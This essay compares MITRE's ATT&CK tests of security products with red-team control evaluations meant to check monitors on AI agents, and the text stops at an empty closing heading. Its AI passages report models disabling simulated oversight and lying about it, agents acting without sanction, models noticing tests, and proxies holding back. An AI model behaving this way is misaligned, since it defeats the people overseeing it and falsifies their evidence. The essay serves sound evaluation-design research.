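# What Tests of Security Products Show About Designing Red-Team Evaluations for AI Control

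## Security product tests and AI control evaluations: the common problem

Companies and governments install software on their computers to catch intruders. Since 2018, MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has run public tests that the makers of this software can choose to enter. In each test, a team of specialists imitates a known group of hackers, and MITRE publishes what each product detected. AI safety researchers now face a similar testing problem. They want to know whether the safeguards around an AI system would hold if the system worked against its developers, and they call the study of such safeguards AI control. Both fields need to find out whether a defence works against an opponent that plans, before that opponent attacks.

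Security product tests have a public record that goes back years, while AI control has much less of one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with contributions from more than 100 experts, still called the field "nascent".

### How security products are tested

The tests centre on endpoint detection and response (EDR) systems. An endpoint is a device on a network, such as a laptop, a phone or a server. EDR software continuously records activity on the device (which programs start, what they open, which other machines they contact), checks that record against rules, raises alerts, and can block an action or shut a program down. In a memorandum to federal agencies, the White House (2021) similarly defined EDR as continuous monitoring and collection of endpoint data combined with automated analysis and response.

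A record that something happened, with no judgement about whether it was malicious, is called telemetry. Making that judgement is harder than recording the activity, because an administrator repairing a server and an intruder exploring it may run the same commands. A product that raises an alert at every such command will overwhelm its users with false positives, which are alerts or blocks triggered by harmless activity.

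To compare products, testers need a shared vocabulary for what attackers do. MITRE's ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attacker behaviour, arranged by tactic (the aim) and technique (the means). MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the catalogue gives an example of a tactic, a technique and a procedure. The tactic is credential access, which means getting hold of passwords or their equivalents. The technique is credential dumping, which means copying credentials from where the operating system keeps them. A procedure is one concrete way of carrying out the technique. Here the intruder uses PowerShell, a scripting tool that comes with Windows, to inject code into lsass.exe, the Windows program that handles logins, and then reads credentials from that program's memory. Procedures matter for testing because a product that recognises this one may miss another for the same technique, and a tick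 beside "credential dumping" would hide the gap.

MITRE compiles ATT&CK mainly from public threat intelligence and incident reports, and concedes that it cannot get to all of them. The catalogue therefore covers only what attackers have done that someone noticed and reported.

An adversary emulation is a test that reproduces the documented behaviour of one particular attacker. The *methodology overview* from MITRE Engenuity, a foundation that MITRE set up and that ran the tests for some years, explains why testers work this way. ATT&CK keeps growing and each technique has many possible procedures, so testers have to be selective, and they can use a real attacker's behaviour to choose what to test. That behaviour also gives the steps a logical order, which a list of isolated techniques would lack.

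In a security test, the red team plays the attacker and the blue team defends. In a purple team exercise, the two cooperate so that the defenders learn from what the attackers did. Trifiletti, in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, calls MITRE's programme a purple team exercise because vendors and MITRE's staff work through the tests together. Past rounds have imitated APT29, a group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence, and FIN7, a criminal group known for stealing payment-card data. Vendors enter voluntarily. MITRE does not rank the products, so buyers have to work out for themselves which one suits them.

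### What a control evaluation asks

"Control" has a loose and a strict sense in AI safety. The glossary in Casper and Mindermann's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the loose sense, which covers monitoring any finished system and intervening when needed. An earlier edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), uses the strict sense, describing "AI control" as monitoring and intervening effectively even if the AI system is actively trying to subvert the safeguards. *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, similarly defines control protocols as safety measures "robust to intentional subversion by AI systems". From here on, "AI control" has the strict sense and refers to safeguards meant to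 prevent serious harm even if the AI system they monitor is working against its developers.

A common safeguard of this kind is a monitor, a system (often another AI model) that reviews an AI agent's actions and flags suspicious ones. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human supervision, for instance by writing and running code. A monitor may examine the agent's inputs and outputs, the reasoning it writes out before acting, or the activity inside the model. Monitors resemble EDR, and Casper and Mindermann note that conventional AI monitoring often parallels cybersecurity techniques.

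A control evaluation tests such safeguards. UK AISI describes the purpose of these evaluations as producing evidence that models could not cause catastrophic harm even if they were scheming (pursuing their own aims while hiding them from the people in charge). Such an evaluation is meant to show what would happen if the AI were hostile, without determining whether it is.

This is why the evaluation needs a red team. If a developer runs the monitor on an agent's ordinary work and the agent never does anything hostile, every alert is a false positive, and the developer can't calculate what share of hostile actions the monitor would catch because there were none to count. A clean record also doesn't establish that the agent is safe, because an agent with hostile aims and good judgement would behave well for as long as it expected to be caught.

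So the red team uses a proxy for a hostile AI, a model that it has instructed or trained to misbehave, and runs it in an environment that resembles the one where the real system will work. The proxy has a legitimate main task, such as software engineering, and may attempt a harmful side task. UK AISI gives the example of loosening the security restrictions that protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It is uncertain whether the proxy behaves as a truly hostile AI would. UK AISI lists more realistic red-team AIs and environments among the field's unsolved problems, and wants to move from handwritten instructions towards behaviour trained into the model.

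### Where the two kinds of test correspond

Spring and Bawa, writing in *AI Red Teaming* as officials of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, treat AI evaluation as a branch of software testing. They argue that AI evaluators should draw on that field's more than four decades of practice instead of reinventing its methods. They respond to the usual reasons for thinking AI is different by arguing that other software has the same traits. Other software can also endanger people, as it did in the 1980s, when software flaws in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine led to several deaths. The software in a car's brakes must also cope with situations its designers did not foresee. Other software can be unpredictable too. In 2021, a flaw in the web server NGINX meant that changing a few bytes of input could give an attacker full control of the machine.

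These replies are fair, but none of them deals with software that can tell a test from real use or that may act on its own aims. In this respect, the emulation tests resemble control evaluations more closely than software testing in general does, because they at least assume an opponent.

| Role | Security product test | AI control evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the defence | Vendor | AI developer |
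| Defence under test | EDR or similar product | Safeguard, such as a monitor |
| Opponent | Hacking group that the red team emulates | AI system that the evaluators assume to be hostile |
| Relies on the result | Buyer | Whoever relies on the safety claim, such as a regulator or the developer's own management |

The last row fits least well. A buyer mostly wants to know which of several products is better, while a regulator reading a developer's safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting) wants to know whether one set of safeguards is good enough. Comparing them with a rival's safeguards does not show this.

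### Limits of the comparison

AI testers mostly work from hypotheses, whereas security testers have records of real attackers. Bengio and colleagues describe scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system as "hypothesised", and report that experts disagree about whether they are plausible. Casper and Mindermann call the assessment of this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Some evidence comes from laboratory tests, in which models that researchers told to reach a goal "at all costs" have switched off simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. There are now real incidents too. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. In September 2026 it also reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned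 supply-chain attacks (attacks by way of software or suppliers that the target trusts) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Scenario designers can copy cases like these, but the cases do not yet amount to anything like ATT&CK.

The AI being monitored may also recognise a test. An EDR product cannot tell that an intruder is a MITRE employee, though its vendor may well know. AI models sometimes do notice that they are being tested, and behave differently when they do. Casper and Mindermann cite Anthropic's Claude 4.6, which often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. It did so often enough that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that its evaluations could not offer reliable evidence of the model's actual alignment. A control evaluation is less exposed to this problem than a test of character, because the red team deliberately gets its proxy to attack. It is still exposed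 to some degree, because a proxy that holds back, or attacks less cleverly than it could, makes the safeguard look better than it is.

Another difference is that an AI developer often builds both the safeguard and the AI it monitors, whereas no hacking group helps to write the EDR product meant to detect it. The developer can therefore rerun the same model thousands of times, inspect its internal workings and retrain it as a red-team proxy, none of which a vendor can do with APT29. But the developer also has a commercial interest in the results for both the safeguard and the AI. Developers also increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems internally, including for safety evaluations. Casper and Mindermann point out that the alignment of those overseers is unverified, so they could have the same faults as the systems they oversee.

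A single miss can also do more harm in AI control. An intrusion into a company usually takes many steps, and a product that catches several of them may give the defenders time to act even if it misses the rest, so an average over steps is a rough but sensible measure. An AI agent with broad permissions might need only one action to do the harm. Suppose two monitors each catch 90 of 100 hostile actions, but one misses ten minor actions of different kinds while the other misses all ten attempts to copy the model's weights to an outside server. Their averages are identical, but the second is worthless against theft of the model. Security buyers face a milder version of this problem, but a control evaluation is meant to rule out catastrophe and so has to measure the worst case. Evidence about the worst case is inherently weak because, as Casper and Mindermann note, the worst behaviour that an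 assessment finds is only a lower bound on the worst that could happen.

### Four design questions

Anyone who designs a control evaluation has to make four choices that the designers of security tests have already had to make in public.

A red team works from a threat model, which is a description of who might do what to the system. It determines what the testers may try and what counts as a failure. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, gives the example of a bank that hires people to break into its vault. The bank gives them lockpicks and rope if it fears burglars, or personnel files if it fears confidence tricksters. If the equipment does not match the real threat, the vault stays shut and the bank gains a false sense of security. MITRE can take much of its threat model from the record of a real group, but a control evaluator has to invent more of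 it. Those choices matter because the selection of attacks can make an evaluation of a monitor misleading, as UK AISI described in a case study published in November 2026.

Testers also have to decide what to publish. Full logs let outsiders check and analyse a result themselves, but they can overwhelm a reader. A single score is easy to compare but hides the variation underneath. MITRE publishes detailed results, but without interpretation or suggestions, according to *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024), an independent reanalysis of several years of data. AI evaluators need to publish the set-up too, because a result may depend heavily on the version of the system, the tools it had and how the testers drew out its behaviour.

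A third choice concerns tuning to the test, which means adjusting a system so that its score rises more than its performance outside the test. A vendor that knows which group MITRE will imitate can prepare for that group, and only some of that preparation will help real customers as well as raise the score. AI developers have the same opportunity whenever they know the scenarios in advance. Casper and Mindermann describe one remedy, a double-blind arrangement in which the developer cannot learn exactly which evaluations the outside evaluator runs and the evaluator has no direct access to the model's parameters. However, a developer that never sees the scenarios cannot easily learn from them or dispute them.

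Last, the designer must decide whether to score detection or prevention. In a detection test, the product may only observe while the attack runs to its end, so the test shows how much of the whole attack the product can detect. In a protection test, the product may block the attack, which is closer to what a customer wants, but an early block leaves the later steps untested. False positives also do more harm when the product can block, because a wrong block can stop legitimate work, while a wrong alert takes an analyst a few minutes. The same holds for a monitor over an AI agent, but a flagged action may go to a person for review. UK AISI suggests that control evaluations may therefore need to estimate how accurately people can audit unsafe behaviour under time constraints, since an alert prevents nothing if the reviewer approves the action.

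## How MITRE chooses an attacker and runs an announced test

A round of MITRE's evaluation of enterprise security products takes most of a year. For the 2024 round, MITRE opened the call for vendors on 30 January (MITRE, 2024) and published the results on 11 December. The MITRE Engenuity sign-up page gave 30 April as the deadline and scheduled testing from the third quarter. It also listed the subject as ransomware and North Korean attacks on macOS, so vendors knew roughly what to expect months ahead. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, said the team that does this work has 12 to 15 people, in an interview for Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025).

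### Choosing the attacker

MITRE begins with threat intelligence, which is evidence of what real attackers have done. According to Trifiletti, analysts survey current threats, review intelligence reports, malware samples and alerts, and choose the adversaries. They then analyze how those adversaries operate and what they want.

MITRE usually explains why it chose a group. For the round that emulated Carbanak and FIN7, MITRE Engenuity wanted groups that attack for money, because the groups in earlier rounds had been more interested in espionage. Carbanak and FIN7 had stolen more than $1 billion from hundreds of businesses over five years. For the 2023 round, MITRE (2023) chose Turla, a Russia-based group that has infected institutions in more than 50 countries. It cited Turla's stealth, its relevance to many sectors and the breadth of public reporting on its methods. Because MITRE needs public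 reporting, a dangerous group that leaves little trace is a poor candidate.

MITRE does not always emulate a single group. In 2024 it looked for behaviour common to many ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment (MITRE, 2024). It modelled this test on two ransomware families, LockBit and CL0P, and ran a separate emulation of North Korean malware.

### From reports to a script

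The emulation plan sets out what the red team will do, in what order and with which tools, and links each action to an ATT&CK technique. MITRE groups the actions into steps, such as getting into the network, and divides each step into substeps, the smallest actions that it scores separately. The 2023 plan had 19 steps and 143 substeps, according to Cynet's *1H 2026 Examination of Cyber Hostility and Operations*. Developers then write malware and other tools that imitate the attacker group's own.

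Outsiders can check how closely MITRE's scenarios copy real attacks, and one participant, Sophos, did. Its *Game of clones* compares the 2025 scenarios with published reports on the real groups. One scenario imitated Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group. It began with an emailed document containing a link to an archive file. A shortcut in the archive started a legitimate Windows program, which loaded a malicious library stored beside it, and the malicious code then moved into another legitimate Windows process. Sophos found almost the same chain in a report by the security company Trend Micro on a backdoor called TONESHELL. Later the intruder opened a hidden connection through Visual Studio Code, a Microsoft program for writing software, as attackers had done in a campaign against governments in Southeast Asia. Elsewhere in the scenario, a web page delivered malware using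 code that disguised a function's name by cutting an encoded string into pieces. The real group's code had used the same string, cut in different places.

Sophos also found differences from real attacks. The red team went straight from the first infected machine to the domain controller, the server that manages everyone's logins, without first stealing credentials or gaining extra privileges. It ran only three commands to explore the network, fewer than Sophos would expect from a real intruder. It also used separate tools to collect and send out files, although the malware it was imitating has built-in functions for this that would probably be harder to detect. Sophos still judged the realism to be high. It has a reason to be generous, because it advertises its results in these tests, but it names the reports it relied on, so a sceptic can repeat the comparison.

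### Building the network

MITRE's *Infrastructure for ATT&CK Evaluations* describes the fictional organisation that the red team attacked in the 2025 tests. It had two isolated networks, one for detection tests and one for protection tests. The detection network had 14 virtual machines, 11 in the organisation's simulated offices and 3 in a simulated cloud environment. These machines included a domain controller, an email server, file servers, a single sign-on server (which lets staff log in once for many services) and four desktops. The protection network had 12 machines. Vendors had no access to the red team's own computers. MITRE has published the configuration files, so anyone with the skills and an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account can rebuild the whole setup.

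A simulated network has quirks that a real one would not. Sophos noticed that the "office" machines were rented from AWS and were in the same AWS organisation as the cloud servers. The intruder could therefore use an AWS management tool to run commands on office desktops and servers, an arrangement Sophos called atypical.

### The days of the test

Vendors install their products in the network, and then the red team starts the attack. Cynet reports that in 2023 the first two days were for detection and the third was for missed items and configuration changes. In the Carbanak and FIN7 round, the red team played Carbanak on the first day and FIN7 on the second, according to Trend Micro's *The Storybook Approach to MITRE ATT&CK*. For each substep, MITRE compares what the product showed with the criteria for a detection.

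In the retests, a vendor that missed an action can adjust its product, for example by changing a detection rule, and the red team repeats the action. If the product now detects it, the vendor gets credit for the detection, but with a label showing that the product was adjusted. In 2024 the retests took place on an optional fourth day, according to Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024*.

MITRE's early rounds tested only detection, and vendors sometimes said their product would have blocked a particular action if MITRE had allowed it to. Dark Reading's *MITRE Engenuity to Evaluate Cybersecurity Products Based on Carbanak and FIN7 Groups* explains that MITRE added protection tests, with blocking switched on, because nobody could check these claims. The tests were optional at first, and 17 of the 29 vendors in the Carbanak and FIN7 round took them. Since 2024 the protection tests have had their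 own plan, made up of what MITRE calls micro-emulations, which are short sequences of techniques that real attackers often use together. The red team runs them as if it had already broken into the network.

After the test, MITRE processes the results, takes feedback and publishes them. The MITRE Engenuity website describes the results as "collaboratively produced with participants". MITRE also publishes the emulation plans for free.

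### What the labels mean

MITRE labels every substep by how much information the product gave its user. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* defines six labels, and the table applies them to the earlier example of an intruder who uses PowerShell to read credentials from lsass.exe.

| Label | What the product provided | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable | Nothing, because the vendor has no sensor on that platform | The machine runs an operating system that the product does not support |
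| None | Nothing that met the criteria, although a sensor was in place | No usable record of the action |
| Telemetry | A record of the event, with no judgement | A log entry that PowerShell opened lsass.exe |
| General | An alert that the event is malicious, without the aim or the means | An alert about suspicious PowerShell activity |
| Tactic | An alert that also gives the aim | The alert adds that the intruder is after credentials |
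| Technique | An alert that gives both the aim and the means | The alert adds that the intruder is dumping credentials from memory |

The two lowest labels are easy to misread. "Not applicable" can also mean that the vendor chose to skip part of the test. CyCraft's *Understanding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Carbanank FIN7 Evaluation Results* explains that vendors in the Carbanak and FIN7 round could opt out of both the Linux portion and the protection tests. Trend Micro points out that "none" means only that the product did not meet MITRE's criteria, so the product may still have noticed something. As a vendor, Trend Micro has an obvious interest in saying this, but a failing result would have the same limitation in any test with fixed criteria.

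General, tactic and technique detections count as analytic detections because each involves a judgement by the product. Visibility is the number of substeps for which the product provided at least telemetry, and analytic coverage is the number for which it provided an analytic detection. Sophos' *Results from the 2023 MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Evaluations Round 5 Turla* reports that the company's product detected 141 of the 143 substeps and provided analytic detections for 140. Both figures give every substep the same weight, whether the intruder is checking the name of the current account or copying the file that holds everyone's passwords.

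MITRE can attach a modifier to a detection. "Delayed" means that the alert appeared significantly later than the action. "Configuration change" means that the product detected the action only after the vendor had adjusted the product during the test. Neither modifier lowers the label, so a technique detection that needed an adjustment still counts as a technique detection in the summary figures, and readers have to check the modifiers to see the difference. Sophos advertised detection of 100% of substeps in 2025 and disclosed in a footnote that the figure came from the configuration-change run. The figure is a fair measure of what the product can do once the vendor knows what it missed, but a customer facing an intruder for the first time would care more about the earlier run.

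### Seven rounds

The figures for the first four rounds in the table below come from *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*. MITRE gave no substep counts when it announced the last two rounds. For 2024, Infosecurity Magazine lists 14 techniques in the North Korean scenario, 16 in the CL0P scenario and 31 in the LockBit scenario.

| Round | Adversary | Participants | Substeps | Platforms |
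|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | APT3 (Chinese espionage group) | 12 | 136 | Windows |
| 2019 | APT29 | 21 | 134 | Windows |
| 2020 | Carbanak and FIN7 | 29 | 174 | Windows, Linux |
| 2022 | Wizard Spider (criminal) and Sandworm (Russian state) | 30 | 109 | Windows, Linux |
| 2023 | Turla | 30 | 143 | Windows, Linux |
| 2024 | LockBit and CL0P ransomware; North Korean malware | 19 | – | Windows, Linux, macOS |
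| 2025 | Scattered Spider (criminal) and Mustang Panda | 11 | – | Windows, Linux, AWS cloud |

MITRE added Linux in the Carbanak and FIN7 round because companies often run their file servers and databases on it. Until then, a product could do well in the evaluation without supporting Linux, and some vendors did not support it. Even in 2022, eight of the 30 participants still didn't. One of that year's nine protection tests was on Linux. Nine of the 17 products that took it blocked the attack, the lowest rate in any of the protection tests.

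The Turla round again covered Windows and Linux but focused on malware that runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, or as a system service. Such malware often has the same permissions as the security product meant to catch it. The 2024 round added macOS, with multi-stage malware that abused legitimate Apple utilities.

The biggest change came in 2025, when MITRE (2025) ran its first emulation in the cloud. The scenario imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal collective known for tricking employees into giving it access. The red team sent an employee a link to a fake login page, stole the session cookies (small files that prove a user has already logged in), and used them to enter the organisation's AWS account. From there it ran commands on other machines. Sophos explains that AWS's audit log recorded that someone had sent a command but hid its contents by default. The EDR record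 on the receiving machine showed the command itself, so a defender needed both sources for a complete account.

The cloud scenario also changed what MITRE was testing. In earlier years most vendors had entered their EDR tool, but in 2025, as Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* notes, they entered combinations of products. Trend Micro used modules for endpoints, networks, the cloud and assessing exposure to attack, while Cyberani ran several tools as part of a managed service. A 2025 result therefore applies to the whole combination, and a customer who buys only the endpoint module should not expect to match it.

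The 2025 test also added reconnaissance and an unmanaged device. Reconnaissance is ATT&CK's name for the tactic of gathering information about a target before breaking in. In the test it took the form of phishing, which gave products a chance to detect the attacker earlier. An unmanaged device is a computer on which the organisation has not installed its security software, such as a contractor's laptop. Forrester found that unmanaged devices were a blind spot for many of the vendors. An EDR product cannot record what happens on a machine where it isn't installed, so it has to detect the intruder from traces elsewhere.

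Widening the scope also created a difficulty for the testers. MITRE planned seven protection tests in 2025 but dropped one, in which the intruder altered the trust settings between login systems. According to Forrester, MITRE dropped it because legitimate administrative activity was hard to tell apart from the malicious actions. A test needs actions that everyone agrees are hostile, and attacks that work through ordinary administration provide fewer of them. If testers leave such attacks out, the published results will look better than they should in the area where detection is hardest.

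### The case for a named attacker

The obvious advantage of copying a real group is realism, because the products face tools and tricks that somebody has actually used.

Another advantage of imitating a named attacker is that outsiders can check the test against published reports. Sophos could list MITRE's departures from the real Mustang Panda only because other companies had published reports on the group. Without such a record, a designer could make a test easier or harder at will, and nobody could show that the choices were odd. The check is weaker for Scattered Spider, which Sophos describes as a loose collective whose methods keep changing. Sophos thinks this gave MITRE more freedom. For instance, the red team used an AWS feature to run PowerShell commands on several machines. This step was plausible, because the group had reportedly used the equivalent feature of Microsoft's cloud,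 but it was partly MITRE's invention, because Sophos knew of no public report of the group doing this on AWS.

The evaluations also give vendors and buyers a shared vocabulary, because every result refers to an ATT&CK technique. But readers may mistake detection of one procedure for detection of the whole technique, an objection NetSPI raises in *Painting a Threat Detection Landscape*. MITRE does try to vary its procedures. In 2025, for example, the red team sent stolen files out with curl, a common file-transfer program, once using a renamed copy it had brought along and once using the copy that comes with Windows.

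Repeatability is the most solid of the advantages. The plans and the network configuration are public, and MITRE runs the attacks with Caldera, its own automation software. Few other security tests provide so much material that outsiders can reuse. A company can run an old scenario against its own systems, change a setting and run it again.

### The case against

The main objection to emulation is that it is based on past attacks. MITRE Engenuity describes the evaluations as covering "known adversary behavior" and advises buyers to consider other factors. In September 2025, Infosecurity Magazine quoted Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at the vendor CrowdStrike, calling the evaluations "outdated, overly endpoint-focused, detached from real-world threats". He still saw value in testing against attackers' documented methods.

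The details of the 2025 round, which MITRE published three months later, do not support all of this. The cloud scenario went well beyond endpoints. For some methods, the delay between real attacks and their emulation was also short. The report on TONESHELL had appeared earlier the same year, and the reporting on the Visual Studio Code trick dated from 2024. A delay of about a year is tolerable if attackers keep reusing their methods. The harder problem is that a buyer can learn little from a good score against a well-documented group about how a product handles methods that are never documented.

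Coverage is also narrow. Most rounds emulated one or two groups, and each of the first four rounds included only 46 to 53 techniques. A product's strengths may happen to match the group that MITRE picks. A newer test covers a wider range of attackers. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that SE Labs, a British testing company, is running a six-month programme called PIVOT, in which its testers imitate state-backed groups and other attackers. The programme's results are due in January 2027.

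Finally, the rounds are hard to compare because the adversary, the platforms and the scoring change. The 2018 labels included "indicator of compromise", "enrichment" and "specific behavior", and MITRE never published a conversion to the labels that replaced them. Up to 2020, a product could receive several detections for one substep, but in 2022 MITRE counted only the most informative one. In 2024 it removed telemetry as a category, so a bare record of an event no longer earned its own label, although it had counted towards visibility a year earlier. Chelmo (2026), in *Decoding the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK® Evals*, complains that the presentation of the results also changes every year. A vendor's figure may therefore rise from one round to the next because the product improved, the attack was easier to detect, or MITRE counted differently.

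MITRE replies that nobody should use the results this way. Clancy told Infosecurity Magazine that the evaluation is not a longitudinal benchmark, meaning one that measures change over time. He said its purpose is to show how well a product detects a particular attacker, and that MITRE needs a different adversary each year to cover new classes of threat. He added that the team tries to make each test harder than the last.

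This seems right about what the data can support, but it is hard to reconcile with some of MITRE's other statements. When the Carbanak and FIN7 results came out, Frank Duff, who then led the evaluations, said that "we're also seeing improved capabilities from the products each time". A series of different and ever harder tests cannot establish that products improved over time. Trifiletti also recalls that MITRE started the programme partly because other testers' methods varied so much that their results were hard to compare. MITRE solved that problem within each round by giving every product the same attack, but it changes the test between rounds, which makes results from different rounds hard to compare.

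MITRE could have kept part of the test constant, for instance by repeating one old scenario every year alongside the new one. The repeated part would show whether products were improving against that attack, although vendors would have had years to prepare for it. MITRE has chosen to standardise the scoring instead. In its *RSAC Conference 2026* programme, the MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense promised a "unified scoring framework" for the 2026 round. This should make the labels easier to follow, but scores on the same scale still aren't comparable if the attacks differ in difficulty.

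Designers of AI control tests have little history of hostile AI to copy, so MITRE's 2024 approach, which modelled behaviour common to many attackers, may suit them better than imitating a single attacker. But public reports let Sophos compare the test's attacker with the real one, and outsiders could not check an invented attacker this way. Designers could partly make up for this by publishing whether each step in a scenario came from a real incident, a laboratory finding or their own conjecture. Readers could then judge how much of the result depends on conjecture.

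## What independent reanalysis of the published results found

MITRE publishes a label for each product on every substep and leaves others to draw overall conclusions. Five researchers at Northwestern University and Zhejiang University tried to do so in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* by analysing the first four rounds, which ended in 2022. In those rounds, products from 37 vendors made about 16,400 detections across 82 techniques. The findings exclude later rounds and describe products that are more than four years old.

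### Four scores for the same results

The researchers use four ratios, each of which can be calculated for a product (over all the substeps it faced) or a technique (over all the products that faced it). In the table, a substep is "recorded" if the product provided at least telemetry for it, and "flagged" if it has an analytic detection.

| Metric | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | recorded substeps ÷ all substeps | Whether the product raised an alert |
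| Analytic coverage | flagged substeps ÷ recorded substeps | Everything the product failed to record, and how informative the alerts were |
| Confidence | (4 × technique + 3 × tactic + 2 × general + 1 × telemetry detections) ÷ (4 × recorded substeps) | Unrecorded substeps, and any evidence that the weights match the value of an alert to an analyst |
| Quality | recorded substeps without a "delayed" or "configuration change" modifier ÷ recorded substeps | Unrecorded substeps, the length of a delay, and the difference between a delay and an adjustment |

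MITRE calculates its own analytic coverage as the number of flagged substeps out of all substeps, so the reanalysis uses the same name for a different figure. The researchers chose the confidence weights by intuition and say better data could refine them. With these weights, a general alert is worth exactly half as much as one that identifies the technique. Like MITRE's figures, all four metrics weight every substep equally, and none includes false positives.

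An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of metric. Over 100 substeps, product A records 95 and flags 50 of them, while product B records 70 and flags 65. A's alerts all identify the technique, and B's are all general. Nineteen of A's recorded substeps carry a modifier, as do 7 of B's.

| Metric | Product A | Product B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 95 ÷ 100 = 95% | 70 ÷ 100 = 70% | A |
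| Analytic coverage (researchers' version) | 50 ÷ 95 = 53% | 65 ÷ 70 = 93% | B |
| Analytic coverage (share of all substeps) | 50 ÷ 100 = 50% | 65 ÷ 100 = 65% | B |
| Confidence | (4 × 50 + 45) ÷ (4 × 95) = 64% | (2 × 65 + 5) ÷ (4 × 70) = 48% | A |
| Quality | 76 ÷ 95 = 80% | 63 ÷ 70 = 90% | B |

The better product depends on the buyer. A company whose staff search old records after an incident would get more from A, because it failed to record only five substeps. A company that waits for alerts would probably prefer B. B's vendor could also raise its analytic coverage to 100% by no longer recording the five substeps that B doesn't flag. Customers would lose those records and gain nothing, so it is unwise to consider analytic coverage without visibility.

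Real products differed in much the same way. In the Carbanak and FIN7 round, CrowdStrike's product had 87.4% visibility and 46.2% analytic coverage, while FireEye's had 78.2% and 90.3%. The averages were 80.8% and 69.8%. Of the 29 products, 18 were about equally strong on both measures, six were stronger at recording, and five at flagging.

### How much products improved between 2020 and 2022

Average analytic coverage rose from 69.8% in the Carbanak and FIN7 round to 85.5% in the Wizard Spider and Sandworm round. Coverage also varied less between techniques, with the standard deviation falling from 16% to 8%. Average visibility across techniques stayed at about 80%, so most of the gain came from how products judged the events they saw. Multiplying average coverage by average visibility suggests that products flagged roughly 56% of all substeps in the earlier round and 68% in the later one.

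Alerts also became more informative. The median confidence score for a technique rose from 50% in the APT29 round to 72% and then 88% in the next two rounds. A product would score 50% if it produced only general alerts. Products also drew on more kinds of data. MITRE listed 9 data sources in the APT29 round, 25 in the next and 41 in 2022. The researchers link this increase to better detection, but MITRE also changed how it named the sources, and more specific names would raise the count even if products used the same data.

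The researchers conclude that the whole industry improved. They may well be right, but the results don't show whether the products got better or the vendors were better prepared. By 2022 many vendors had been through earlier rounds and knew how MITRE scored. They also had time to prepare for the groups MITRE had announced. The attack and some of the participants had also changed between rounds.

For a cleaner comparison, testers would run the 2020 and 2022 versions of a product against the same attack, one the vendor had not seen when it built either version. Neither of MITRE's two attacks would work, because the vendor had prepared the newer version for the 2022 attack and by then had also had two years to study the 2020 one.

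The data also lack any count of false positives, and without one, higher coverage might only mean more alerts. A product that flagged everything would have perfect analytic coverage. Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* reports that some vendors had issued thousands of alerts in a single scenario in the past. *MITRE ATTACK Evaluations Round 3*, from the software company OpenText, offers for download the two sets of rules that the company used in the Carbanak and FIN7 round, one for the first two days and one for the third. It says that the second set caught many cases that the first had missed, but "generates more False Positives". OpenText's product had one of the two lowest quality scores in that round, at around 60%, because many of its detections were late or needed an adjustment.

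MITRE filled part of this gap in 2024, when it added harmless background activity to the test and began to report false positives and the number of alerts. Forrester has since reanalysed that round, and its *Go Beyond the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluation* announces a tool for estimating the cost of using each product to detect the attacks.

Two other omissions limit the use of the older results. The "delayed" modifier does not include the length of the delay, so an alert that came minutes late may look the same as one that came hours late. MITRE also did not release the underlying system logs, so researchers cannot run a new detection method on the same events and compare it with the commercial products.

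The researchers expected their framework to stay usable because MITRE's scoring had stabilized. But visibility and confidence both depend on the telemetry category, which MITRE dropped later in 2024, so nobody can extend these two trend lines to the present without redefining the measures.

### Attacks that resemble ordinary work

Products had the most trouble with attackers who did things that employees also do in their normal work. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* compares how often products recorded each of 63 attack techniques and how often they flagged the activity they had recorded.

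| Technique | What the attacker does | Visibility | Analytic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Share Discovery | Looks for shared folders on the network | 100% | 90.1% |
| Email Collection | Gathers the victim's email | 95.2% | 37.5% |
| Access Token Manipulation | Takes on another user's permissions | 42.9% | 80.6% |
| Exfiltration Over C&C Channel | Sends stolen data out over the connection used to control the malware | 43.7% | 22.6% |

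The problems in the two middle rows need different fixes. Nearly every product recorded the email collection, so better sensors would hardly have helped. The difficulty was telling the intruder from an employee using Outlook. With access tokens, fewer than half of the products recorded anything, but those that did usually recognised an attack. Fifteen of the 63 techniques followed the same pattern as email collection, with above-average visibility and below-average analytic coverage. Only six had the opposite pattern.

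Network traffic was another weak point. In the Carbanak and FIN7 round, only about 40% of products recorded the attacker's use of encrypted channels or of application protocols such as HTTPS, the protocol for secure web pages, while more than 80% recorded the techniques that opened a basic network connection. The researchers infer that most products logged that a connection existed but ignored the protocol running over it.

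Security specialists call it "living off the land" when an attacker uses legitimate tools and functions already on the machine. The researchers argue that products have to judge such actions by what happened around them. For example, a program that reads the passwords saved in Chrome may be harmless, but it is much more suspicious if somebody downloaded it from an unknown source a minute earlier.

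### Whether the recorded steps connect

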